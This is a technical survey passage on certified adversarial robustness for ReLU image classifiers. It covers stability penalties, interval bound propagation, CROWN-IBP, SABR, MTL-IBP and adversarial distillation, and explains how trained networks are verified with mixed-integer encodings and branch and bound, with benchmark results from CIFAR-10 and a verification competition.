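On CIFAR-10 the loss was less attractive. At 2/255 it raised certified accuracy only from 45.5% to 45.9% and reduced clean accuracy from 64.6% to 61.1%. At 8/255 it raised certified accuracy from 7.1% to 20.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5% and accuracy under attack fell from 31.3% to 26.8%. The network became much easier to verify but less robust to attack. MMR with adversarial training certified almost the same share at 2/255 on the same architecture, with 3.5 points more clean accuracy. On MNIST it certified 96.4%,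 about two points more than Xiao and colleagues' network.

### Bound penalties in surrogate models

Similar penalties are also used outside robustness. Engineers sometimes train a ReLU network to imitate a function that is slow to evaluate, then search for the input that minimises the network's output. This search is also a mixed-integer program with a binary variable for each unstable unit, but the bounds must hold for every permitted input, not just those in a small ball.

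Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, tested several penalties meant to make that program easier to solve. One is the average width u − l of the bounds. Another is the average of min(|l|, u), which measures how far an unstable unit is from becoming stable, with stable units counted as zero. A third uses the solver's linear relaxation, which lets the yes-or-no variables take any value between 0 and 1. It penalises the gap between the network's true output at a training input and the lowest output that the relaxation allows there.

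These results are for a network with five hidden layers of 50 units, trained to approximate a test function with five inputs and many local minima. Every penalty had a weight of 0.0001, and the solver's time limit was 1,800 seconds.

| Penalty | Unstable units | Solve time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | over 1,800 s |
| ReLU-stability loss | 247 | over 1,800 s |
| Distance to stability | 108 | 25.6 s |
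| Bound width | 94 | 3.8 s |
| Relaxation gap | 250 | 20.5 s |
| Bound width and relaxation gap | 88 | 0.5 s |

The relaxation penalty left every unit unstable but made the program much easier to solve. It worked best combined with the bound-width penalty, and Tsay reports competitive accuracy for that combination. Training took roughly 1.4 to 3 times as long with the bound penalties and usually 4 to 11 times as long with the relaxation penalty. The extra training time can be worthwhile for a surrogate that many later optimisations will use.

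The ReLU-stability loss had almost no effect here, and even raising its weight a hundredfold did not bring the solve time below the limit. The shape of tanh probably explains this. Its slope is greatest when lu = −1 and almost disappears when the bounds are wide. With l = −3 and u = 3, the slope is less than a millionth of its maximum, so training gets practically no signal from the units furthest from stability. Distance to stability has the same slope however wide the bounds are. Xiao and colleagues worked with small perturbation sets, where the bounds are much narrower, so Tsay's result doesn't contradict theirs, but it suggests that distance to stability is the safer choice when bounds start out wide.

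### Why training moved to output bounds

Training directly on computed output bounds was already giving better results on CIFAR-10 when these robustness penalties appeared. In Xiao and colleagues' own comparison, the best such method at 2/255 had 53.9% certified and 68.3% clean accuracy, compared with 45.9% and 61.1% for the stability loss. Near 8/255, the best had 35.2% and 54.2%, compared with 20.3% and 40.5%, although it was tested at a slightly smaller radius and on only 500 images.

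One likely reason is that an unstable unit can be harmless. In the small network, unit 2 switches off within radius 0.20, but that only sets the rival class's output to zero. MMR with a threshold of 0.3 penalises the nearby boundary anyway, and the stability loss penalises the unit. A loss on output bounds penalises instability only to the extent that it loosens the bound on the margin, so training can keep unstable units where they are needed. Xiao and colleagues suspected that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable units than their loss allowed.

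MMR also requires far more computation, because it uses the gradient of every hidden unit, whereas interval bounds take about one extra pass. The more units a network has, the harder it is to keep the region distance large.

The older penalties still have an advantage when the verifier is not fixed in advance. Training on one kind of bound can produce a network that only that kind of bound certifies well. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment in which two certification methods each proved less than 10% of inputs robust on networks trained for the other. Sparse weights and stable units help any verifier that splits cases on the state of each unit, and they can be combined with almost any training method. For small fully connected networks, MMR can also provide the exact robust radius of individual inputs without a search, which output bounds normally cannot.

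## Training on computed output bounds

A verifier proves that a network is robust at an input by computing a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set and checking that the bound is positive. If the bound is differentiable and fast to compute, the network can be trained to raise it directly, which is called certified training.

### From a bound to a loss

Cross-entropy depends only on the margins. Write m_s = f_y − f_s for the margin of the correct class y over a rival s. The loss is then

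log(1 + Σ exp(−m_s)),

where the sum runs over all rivals, and it falls whenever any margin grows. Suppose a program has computed a number M_s for each rival such that m_s(x + δ) ≥ M_s for every δ in the perturbation set. Then the loss at every perturbed input is at most

log(1 + Σ exp(−M_s)).

This *bound loss* is an upper bound on the inner maximum in adversarial training, which PGD approaches from below. A bound loss below log 2 ≈ 0.693 also certifies that the input is robust, because if some M_s were zero or negative, its term in the sum would be at least 1 and the bound loss would be at least log 2.

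Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, minimise κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the bound loss. The methods below differ mainly in how they compute M_s.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes M_s with the interval arithmetic that Xiao and colleagues used to find unstable units:

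1. Start with the interval from x_i − ε to x_i + ε for each input.
2. At an affine layer, write the intervals as a vector of centres μ and a vector of half-widths r. The new centres are Wμ + b and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value.
3. At a ReLU, apply the function to both ends of each interval.
4. At the final layer, bound each margin f_y − f_s as a single affine function of the last hidden layer.

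The last step, subtracting the class outputs before bounding them, can give a tighter bound on the margin. If the two outputs are h + 1 and h, with h between 0 and 1, bounding them separately guarantees only a margin of at least 1 − 1 = 0. Subtracting first gives the exact margin, 1.

In the small network at (1, 0.2), with radius r, z₁ lies between 1.2 − 3r and 1.2 + 3r, and z₂ between 0.3 − 2r and 0.3 + 2r. As long as 1.2 − 3r is positive, the margin is therefore at least

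(1.2 − 3r) − (0.3 + 2r) = 0.9 − 5r,

which is positive for every radius below 0.18. The linear-region guarantee reaches 0.15 and the true radius is 0.30. At radius 0.20 the interval bound is −0.10, although the smallest margin in the perturbation set is 0.30. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic, like the product of layer norms, lets one perturbation do its worst to both units at once.

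The bounds take about as much computation as two forward passes. Gowal and colleagues timed one epoch for a small MNIST network at 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with seven-step PGD.

### Linear relaxations and CROWN-IBP

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, keep track of shared inputs by bounding each unit with linear functions instead of constants. Let l and u be bounds on a unit's input z. A unit with l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0 is stable and already linear. For an unstable unit, they replace the equation h = ReLU(z) with three inequalities:

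h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u. The smallest margin that satisfies all the inequalities is the solution of a linear program, and it can't exceed the true minimum.

Solving one linear program per image and rival would be far too slow for training. Wong and Kolter use the dual program instead, because any feasible point of the dual gives a valid lower bound, even if it is not optimal. They find such a point with one modified backward pass:

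1. Start from the coefficients of the margin in the last layer and multiply backwards through the weight matrices.
2. At each stable unit, keep the coefficient if the unit is active and set it to zero if it is inactive.
3. At each unstable unit, multiply the coefficient by u/(u − l). If the coefficient is negative in the margin, also subtract the constant that comes from the upper line.
4. At the input, evaluate the resulting affine function at x and subtract ε times the dual norm of its coefficients.

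At radius 0.20 in the small network, unit 1 is stable and unit 2 has bounds −0.1 and 0.7. The upper line for unit 2 is 0.875(z₂ + 0.1). Substituting this into the margin gives 0.85 + 1.125δ₁ + 1.875δ₂, whose coefficients have l1 norm 3. The margin is therefore at least 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25, which proves robustness where interval bounds fail. For r between 0.15 and 0.40, the relaxation gives a lower bound of 1.05 − 4r on the margin, so it certifies robustness up to a radius of about 0.26.

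The backward pass needs l and u for every hidden unit. Wong and Kolter compute these layer by layer with the same method, treating each unit in turn as an output. This step takes most of the computation. In Gowal and colleagues' timings, a later and faster version of the method still took two minutes per epoch on the network where IBP took 3.5 seconds.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced CROWN-IBP, a compromise that takes l and u from interval bounds and uses a linear relaxation only for the final outputs. Loss fusion, a later refinement, bounds the loss itself instead of each margin separately, which removes a factor equal to the number of classes from the computational complexity. In the small network, CROWN-IBP gives the same bound as Wong and Kolter because interval bounds on the first layer are exact.

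### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Training on looser bounds can produce a network with higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues' IBP network had 32.0% certified accuracy, while the best published result for Wong and Kolter's approach, which uses tighter bounds, was 21.8%.

Part of the explanation is that training changes the network in ways that tighten the interval bounds. After IBP training at 8/255, interval bounds alone certified 31.6% of the test images, and a complete verifier raised this only to 32.0%. The looseness of a bound on an arbitrary network is therefore a poor predictor of its looseness on a network trained with it.

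In the small network with both units active, x₁ affects the margin by +2 through unit 1 and by −1 through unit 2. These effects partly cancel, leaving a true coefficient of 1, but interval arithmetic adds their sizes and gets 3. The effects of x₂ are +1 and +1, which add up to 2 either way. The true rate of change under l∞ is therefore 1 + 2 = 3, and the interval rate is 3 + 2 = 5. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) use the ratio of the true width to the interval width, here 0.6, to measure how strongly training has constrained a network, and call it *propagation tightness*. A ratio near 1 requires weights whose effects hardly ever cancel, a severe restriction that probably accounts for much of the clean accuracy that IBP loses.

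The other part concerns optimisation. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022), Jovanović and colleagues attribute the poor results of tighter relaxations to losses that are discontinuous or highly sensitive to the weights. One source of discontinuity is the choice of lower bound on an unstable unit, which can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. The usual rule in CROWN, the linear relaxation behind CROWN-IBP, picks slope 1 when u exceeds |l| and slope 0 otherwise, so a tiny change in a weight can flip the slope and make the bound on the margin jump. Wong and Kolter's fixed slope u/(u − l) avoids this jump. Interval bounds involve no choice of slope and change continuously with the weights.

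The puzzle depends on the radius, however. At 2/255, the tighter method did better in Gowal and colleagues' own comparison, with 53.9% certified accuracy against 50.0% for IBP. Kaulen and colleagues trained CROWN-IBP on a mixture of its own loss and the plain IBP loss, and used an automatic search to choose how the mixture changed during training. The schedule it chose kept the tighter bound to the end at 2/255 but phased it out almost completely at 8/255. Tight bounds therefore seem to help when the perturbation set is small and few units are unstable, but their drawbacks seem to outweigh the gain when the set is large.

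### What interval analysis can and cannot certify

In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019), Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that, in one sense, ReLU networks can adapt to interval bounds arbitrarily well. For every continuous function on a bounded domain and any error tolerance, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function within that tolerance and whose interval bounds on any box match the function's true range there within the same tolerance.

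Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

A family of margins with a single input t shows how both can be true:

m(t) = 1 − s·ReLU(t − 1 + 1/s) − s·ReLU(−t − 1 + 1/s), with s ≥ 1.

The margin is 1 on a plateau around zero and falls with slope s on either side, reaching zero at t = ±1. The true robust radius at t = 0 is therefore 1 for every s. Propagation over the interval from −r to r assumes that both ReLUs reach their maximum at once, which never happens, so it certifies only radii below 1 − 1/(2s). This limit is 0.50 for s = 1 and 0.95 for s = 10. As s increases, the certified radius approaches 1 but never reaches it.

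No cleverer network with one input can close this gap. Suppose the margin is zero at a and b and positive between them, and suppose interval bounds could prove it positive on every closed interval strictly inside (a, b). The argument goes backwards through the layers:

- The margin is a constant plus a weighted sum of units, and propagation bounds each unit separately. As the closed interval grows towards (a, b), the lower bound on the margin stays positive, yet it can't exceed the margin near a or b, which tends to zero.
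- This forces every unit with a non-zero weight to take the same value at a as at b. It also forces at least one unit to have bounds that lie strictly above that value, or strictly below it, on all the closed intervals.
- The input to that unit's ReLU must then have the same property, so the argument applies again one layer earlier.
- In the first layer, it produces an affine function of t that has equal values at a and b but different values in between. No such function exists.

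So at the midpoint between two decision boundaries, the interval certificate always stops strictly short of the true radius.

Tighter relaxations also have limits. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some convex functions of several inputs, even the tightest relaxation that handles each unit separately is not exact on any ReLU network that computes the function. These results all concern exactness and which networks exist. They give no upper bound on certified accuracy for a data set such as CIFAR-10, and they leave open whether gradient descent can find the networks that the positive theorem shows to exist.

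### The training recipe

Minimising the bound loss at the full radius from the first step usually fails. The initial bounds are so wide that they swamp the differences between classes, and the quickest way to narrow them is to shrink the weights until the network outputs the same thing for every image. Most of the recipe exists to prevent this. For CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues use a network of seven convolutional and linear layers known as CNN7, with batch normalisation before every ReLU, and train it as follows:

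1. Draw the initial weights from a narrow Gaussian distribution.
2. Train for one epoch with the ordinary loss.
3. Raise the radius gradually from zero to its final value, over 80 epochs for 2/255 or 120 epochs for 8/255. During this phase, add the regulariser of Shi and colleagues with a weight of 0.5.
4. Continue at the full radius, up to epoch 160 or 240. Cut the learning rate to a fifth twice during this phase, at epochs 120 and 140 or at epochs 200 and 220.

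Training uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.0005, batches of 128 images, and gradients clipped to an l2 norm of 10.

The initialisation and the regulariser come from *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi and colleagues, 2021). The usual initial weights are too large because they widen the intervals at each layer. If a unit has n inputs and its weights have standard deviation σ, the half-width of its interval is about nσ√(2/π) times the average half-width of its inputs. The ReLU then roughly halves an interval centred on zero. With the usual σ = √(2/n), each layer multiplies the width by about √(n/π), which is 13.5 for a convolution over 3 × 3 patches of 64 channels. Five such layers multiply it by about 450,000. Choosing σ = √(2π)/n keeps the width roughly constant.

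Training can upset this balance again, so the regulariser has one term that penalises growing bounds and another that keeps active and inactive units in balance. The regulariser's weight falls to zero as the radius approaches its final value.

The gradual increase of the radius is called the ramp-up. Recent versions raise the radius exponentially for the first quarter of the phase and linearly after that, so it stays tiny while the network is least stable. Gowal and colleagues found in an ablation that such a schedule was necessary. The final radius may exceed the test radius. For example, on MNIST, Mao and colleagues train at 0.2 to certify at 0.1.

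An l1 penalty on the weights limits overfitting, but only a narrow range of coefficients is useful. For IBP at 2/255, a coefficient of 0.000001 raised certified accuracy from 55.5% to 56.0%, while 0.000005 lowered it to 54.1%. At 8/255, the best coefficient was zero.

Batch normalisation needs care because it makes the bounds depend on the statistics of a batch. Mao and colleagues found implementations that changed these statistics between the ordinary loss and the robust loss in the same training step, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks. They compute the statistics once per batch, from the clean images, and use them for both losses.

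### Dead units and lost accuracy

Even when training is stable, it can narrow the bounds in unwanted ways. A unit whose upper bound is at or below zero outputs an interval of width zero, so IBP training rewards switching units off. Such a unit receives no gradient and rarely becomes active again.

Suppose training lowers the offset of unit 2 in the small network from −0.5 to −1.2. At (1, 0.2) the unit is now inactive throughout the perturbation set of radius 0.20, and the certified radius rises from 0.18 to 0.32. But the unit is the rival class's only output, and it is now zero at every input where x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.2, including inputs that belong to the rival class.

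Dead units are not always harmful, though. Mao and colleagues measured the share of units active on clean MNIST images, which is 43% after ordinary training. At radius 0.1, two of the more advanced methods switched off more units than IBP but had higher clean and certified accuracy. At radius 0.3, the same methods kept more units active than IBP did. None of the certified methods did this on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius.

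The largest drawback is lower clean accuracy. CNN7 reaches 91.3% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 78.7% with PGD at 8/255, but only 48.5% with IBP. The problem is worse with more classes. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, at a radius of just 1/255. Its clean accuracy was 16.0%, compared with 51.2% for ordinary training, and its certified accuracy was 6.1%.

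The simplest way to recover some accuracy is to keep the ordinary loss in the mixture. Gowal and colleagues lowered its weight κ from 1 to ½ during training. Later work dropped the ordinary loss, which Kaulen and colleagues consider a mistake. By tuning κ along with the other settings, they raised the clean accuracy of IBP at 8/255 to 52.6%, from the 48.9% that Shi and colleagues reported, with the same certified accuracy of about 35%.

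### SABR and MTL-IBP

The most successful methods since 2023 combine IBP's overestimate of the worst-case loss with PGD's underestimate.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in *Certified Training* (2023), computes interval bounds on a small part of the perturbation set:

1. Run a PGD attack from x.
2. Place a box of half-width τε around the result, with τ between 0 and 1, and shift it if necessary so that it stays inside the perturbation set.
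3. Propagate intervals from this box and compute the bound loss.

MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma and colleagues, 2024), takes a weighted average of the two losses:

L = (1 − α) L_PGD + α L_IBP.

At α = 0 this is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is IBP. With M attack steps, either method takes about M + 2 times the computation of ordinary training, compared with 2 times for IBP and M + 1 times for PGD.

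In the small network at radius 0.20, the worst perturbation moves the input to (0.8, 0), where the margin is 0.30. With τ = 0.1, SABR places a box of half-width 0.02 around (0.82, 0.02). Inside this box, z₁ is at least 0.60 and z₂ is at most 0.34, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.26. This is much closer to the true minimum than the bound of −0.10 from the full perturbation set.

Neither loss is still guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. SABR's bound covers only the small box, and a worse input may lie outside it if the attack stopped in the wrong place. For MTL-IBP, the worst-case loss lies between L_PGD and L_IBP, so a weighted average of the two can be above or below it. In the small network, the logistic loss is 0.341 at the clean input, 0.554 in the worst case and 0.744 according to the interval bound. If the attack failed to leave the clean input, the weighted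 average would underestimate the worst-case loss for every α below 0.53.

A low loss therefore no longer proves that an input is robust. Even with a perfect attack, α = 0.01 gives a loss of 0.556, which is below log 2, but the interval loss is 0.744, which is above log 2, so interval bounds can't prove this input robust. A separate verifier has to produce the certificates after training. They are still valid, because the verifier doesn't depend on how the weights were trained.

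The right mixture varies greatly with the radius. In the CIFAR-10 configurations that Kaulen and colleagues list among their best, α was 0.001 to 0.002 and τ was 0.01 to 0.03 at radius 2/255, while α was 0.2 to 0.5 and τ was 0.3 to 0.5 at 8/255. The best methods at the small radius are therefore close to adversarial training, with a very small contribution from interval bounds. Reducing α from a high value at first raises both clean and certified accuracy. As α falls further, clean accuracy keeps rising, but certified accuracy eventually collapses because the verifier can no longer prove much.

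Networks trained with so little weight on the bounds also need a stronger verifier. De Palma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 had 51.4% certified accuracy with fast incomplete verification and 63.2% with a complete verifier. Mao and colleagues estimate that 1.5% to 3.4% of the units in their MTL-IBP network are unstable at that radius, compared with 1.0% to 1.3% for IBP. Both shares are small, and unlike the ReLU-stability loss, neither method's loss has a term that counts unstable units.

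### CTBench and the trade-off study

Papers on certified training usually copied the results of earlier methods instead of rerunning them, and put more effort into tuning their own. Mao and colleagues built CTBench to correct this. They reimplemented the main methods in one library, with one architecture and one verifier, and tuned each by grid search. Nearly every method improved on its published certified accuracy, and the older ones often gained most. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the certified accuracy of IBP rose from 52.9% to 56.0%, and that of MTL-IBP from 63.2% to 64.4%. On MNIST at radius 0.3, CTBench reduced the best newer methods' lead over IBP from the published 0.5 percentage points to 0.15.

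CTBench still reports a single configuration per method, chosen mainly for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues argue that this can mislead because each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They instead compared *Pareto fronts*, the sets of configurations where neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. For each method and radius, an automatic search ran 300 training trials, varying all the settings together. The search scored the trials using fast incomplete bounds, and a complete verifier then checked the best ones.

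The table shows CIFAR-10 results for CNN7 from both studies. For Kaulen and colleagues, it gives one configuration from each front.

| Method | Tuning | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Mao and colleagues | 88.7% | about 0% | 78.7% | about 0% |
| IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| CROWN-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.6% | 57.1% | 48.3% | 32.6% |
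| SABR | Mao and colleagues | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.2% | 56.0% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.3% | 60.9% | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.2% | 64.4% | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |

(The zeros for PGD mean that the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.)

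At 2/255 the newer methods are clearly better than IBP, but part of their lead over CROWN-IBP came from unequal tuning. In CTBench, MTL-IBP is 11.2 points ahead of CROWN-IBP in clean accuracy and 7.3 points ahead in certified accuracy. After the search, both leads shrink to about 3.5 points. SABR tends to be best when clean accuracy matters more, while MTL-IBP reaches slightly higher certified accuracy.

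There has been little progress at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 32.0% in 2018 with a different architecture, and the highest on any front was 35.7%, for MTL-IBP. Plain IBP reached 35.4%, and the difference between the two is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was up to 0.5 points. All four methods contribute to the combined front, with plain IBP and CROWN-IBP at its high-accuracy end.

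The finding that earlier advances were exaggerated applies mainly to large radii. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, the search raised MTL-IBP's clean accuracy from 36.0% to 39.8% and its certified accuracy from 27.7% to 30.7%, so the published results had understated what the method could do.

All of these figures are probably somewhat too high, because both studies tuned on the test set, as is usual in the field. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a separate validation set, the fronts were worse at 2/255 for every method and almost always worse at 8/255.

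Certified training narrows the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. In CTBench, the MTL-IBP network at 8/255 had 35.4% certified accuracy and 36.0% accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.6 points. The PGD network had almost the same accuracy under attack (35.9%) and 24 points more clean accuracy, but no certificates. A better form of adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 42.5% on the same architecture.

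### Adversarial distillation

The most recent gains come from replacing the attack half of the mixture. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train a teacher network adversarially and then use its predictions to train a second network, the student, with the same architecture. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

(1 − α) KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α L_IBP.

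P is a network's predicted probabilities, x_adv is the image produced by a PGD attack on the student, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The student thus learns to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. The extra computation consists of training the teacher and running one forward pass through it.

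Melis and colleagues suggest that the teacher's probabilities make a less extreme target than the label. Cross-entropy with a fixed label keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always favours a larger margin. With the teacher's probabilities, the margin between two classes that minimises cross-entropy is finite. If the teacher gives one class 0.90 and another 0.05, that margin is log(0.90/0.05) ≈ 2.9.

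On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT reached 79.2% clean and 65.1% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.7% clean and 35.8% certified accuracy at 8/255. Both certified accuracies are higher than those of any other ReLU network in the comparison. Over three runs at 8/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy averaged 35.8% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, while MTL-IBP's averaged 35.1% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

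AD-CERT's lead is smaller when it is compared with the fronts of Kaulen and colleagues instead of the CTBench figures. It is ahead by about 0.5 points at 2/255 and 0.1 points at 8/255, but on Tiny ImageNet its 28.2% is 2.5 points behind their MTL-IBP. AD-CERT was tuned far less, so similar tuning might restore its lead.

Melis and colleagues also report that AD-CERT beat CC-DIST, which matches the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities, by 5.4 points at 2/255. They ran both methods with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. With its own published settings, CC-DIST had 64.6% certified accuracy, half a point less than AD-CERT, and its clean accuracy was 2.3 points higher.

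At 8/255, SortNet is still well ahead of all of these, with 40.4% certified and 54.8% clean accuracy. Instead of ordinary ReLU layers, it uses layers built from l∞ distances, so that its Lipschitz constant is 1. At 2/255 the order reverses, and SortNet's 56.9% certified accuracy is about eight points below AD-CERT's.

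## Certifying the trained network

The certified accuracy of a trained network depends on both its training and the verifier. A fast verifier fails to certify many robust images, and a complete one can take hours on a single image, so practitioners run the two in sequence.

### From fast checks to slow ones

For each test image:

1. Run the network on the clean image. If the decision is wrong, count the image as not robust and stop.
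2. Compute a fast lower bound on the margin over every rival class, such as an interval bound. If all the bounds are positive, the image is proved robust.
3. Run an attack. If it succeeds, the image is not robust.
4. Pass the remaining images to a complete verifier with a time limit. It returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

Swapping steps 2 and 3 changes only the running time. The bounds prove robustness for most images after certified training but for almost none after plain adversarial training, so in the second case the attack should come first. Kaulen and colleagues split step 2 into three stages. They ran interval bounds, then CROWN-IBP, then CROWN, using each slower bound only on images where the faster ones had failed.

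In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for SuperSimple, an entry that used only the fast steps (an attack and two kinds of linear bound). It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, while the winner settled 3,164. SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 problems on a malware classifier, but on 60 deliberately varied problems from certified training it found 11 counterexamples and no proofs.

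### The mixed-integer encoding and the triangle

A mixed-integer program consists of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe a ReLU network in this form. Affine layers and an l∞ ball are already linear. For an unstable unit with input z, output h and bounds l < 0 < u on z, they add a variable a and the constraints

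h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. The constraints therefore describe ReLU exactly. Minimising the margin subject to all of them gives the true worst case for one rival class.

The difficulty lies in requiring a to be 0 or 1. If a can take any value in between, the program becomes linear and fast to solve. The smallest a that the third constraint allows is h/u, and substituting it into the fourth gives

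h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is the upper line of Wong and Kolter's triangle. The triangle relaxation is therefore the exact encoding without the whole-number requirement.

For the small network at (1, 0.2) and radii r between 0.15 and 0.40, the relaxation again gives a lower bound of 1.05 − 4r on the margin, which is positive up to r = 0.2625. The minimum occurs when both inputs fall by r. This leaves z₂ at 0.3, halfway between its bounds, where the upper line is at half of z₂'s upper bound, so unit 2 can output up to 0.15 + r.

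At r = 0.28 the bound is −0.07, although the network is robust at that radius. The relaxation reaches this value at (0.72, −0.08) by setting a to 0.5, as if the unit were half active, and giving the unit an output of 0.43. The unit's real output at that point is 0.30, and the real margin is 0.06.

### Branch and bound

To remove such false solutions, a verifier considers the two states of a unit separately. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier complete verifiers were versions of one algorithm:

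1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If it is positive, stop with a proof.
2. Otherwise, run the real network at the input where the relaxation found its minimum. If the real margin is negative there, stop with a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable unit and split the problem in two. In one half z ≥ 0 and h = z, and in the other z ≤ 0 and h = 0.
4. Bound both halves, discard any with a positive bound, and continue with the remaining subproblem that has the lowest bound.

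The proof is complete when no subproblem remains. The procedure must end, because the relaxation is exact once every unit has a fixed state.

For the small network at r = 0.28, one split is enough. With unit 2 active, the margin is at least 0.9 − 3r = 0.06. With unit 2 inactive, the margin equals z₁, which is at least 0.36. At r = 0.32 no split is needed, because the relaxation's minimum lies at (0.68, −0.12), where the real margin is −0.06. Branch and bound therefore recovers the exact radius of 0.30.

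A verifier can also split the range of an input instead of the state of a unit. This works well for networks with few inputs, but halving each of the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image once would produce 2^3072 pieces. Branching on units is far more efficient in high dimensions, according to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022). The choice of unit also matters, so Bunel and colleagues use a fast formula based on Wong and Kolter's bound to estimate how much each split would raise the lower bound, then pick the split with the largest estimated increase.

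Solving a linear program for every subproblem is slow in a large network. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, mostly uses CROWN's linear bounds instead, which can be computed on a graphics processor, and improves them in two ways. α-CROWN raises the bound by using gradient ascent to adjust the slope of the lower line on each unstable unit. β-CROWN adds a multiplier for every split, so that the bound accounts for the unit's input being restricted to one side of zero.

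In the inactive half of the example, z₂ ≤ 0, so for any multiplier β ≥ 0 the margin z₁ is at least z₁ + βz₂. This sum is affine in the inputs, and the dual norm gives its minimum over the whole perturbation set. That minimum is 0.36 with β = 0 and 0.66 with β = 1, which is the exact minimum of the margin on that half. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the search for a good one can stop at any time without invalidating the proof.

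### What drives the running time

Only unstable units need splitting, but each split can double the number of subproblems. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST networks at an l∞ radius of 0.1. In the table, "bounds" means training on Wong and Kolter's bounds, and the last network was trained on a different kind of bound.

| Network | Training | Hidden units | Unstable units | Mean time |
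|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer | other bounds | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The network with 500 units took almost seven times as long to certify as the one with 48,064, although the two had similar numbers of unstable units. This is partly because simple bounds ruled out about seven of the nine rival classes in the large network and none in the small one.

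These networks differ in several respects, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of instability. ReLUSplitter, one of the competition's benchmarks, provides better evidence. It rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to verify.

The bounds on each unit's input determine how many units count as unstable. Tjeng and colleagues compute interval bounds first and solve linear programs only for units whose input sign is still uncertain. On the first network in the table, using linear programs for every unit raised the mean time from 3.5 to 7.8 seconds. Replacing l and u with −M and M, as some earlier encodings did, raised it to 4,598 seconds.

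### What sizes are feasible

The competition gave all tools hardware of equal cost. The table shows the share of problems that the best tool settled, by proof or counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
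| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The VGG-16 result shows that verifiers can process a network of that size, but not that they could certify one at the radii common in robustness research. Some of the 18 problems perturb only a single pixel, and those that perturb every pixel presumably use a tiny radius, since an ordinary image classifier is not robust at the usual radii.

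The residual networks are a better guide. Their problems are harder than average because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, removed those that plain CROWN could prove. The time limit was 100 seconds. But the CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN bounds, so the result does not carry over to networks of the same size trained without bounds.

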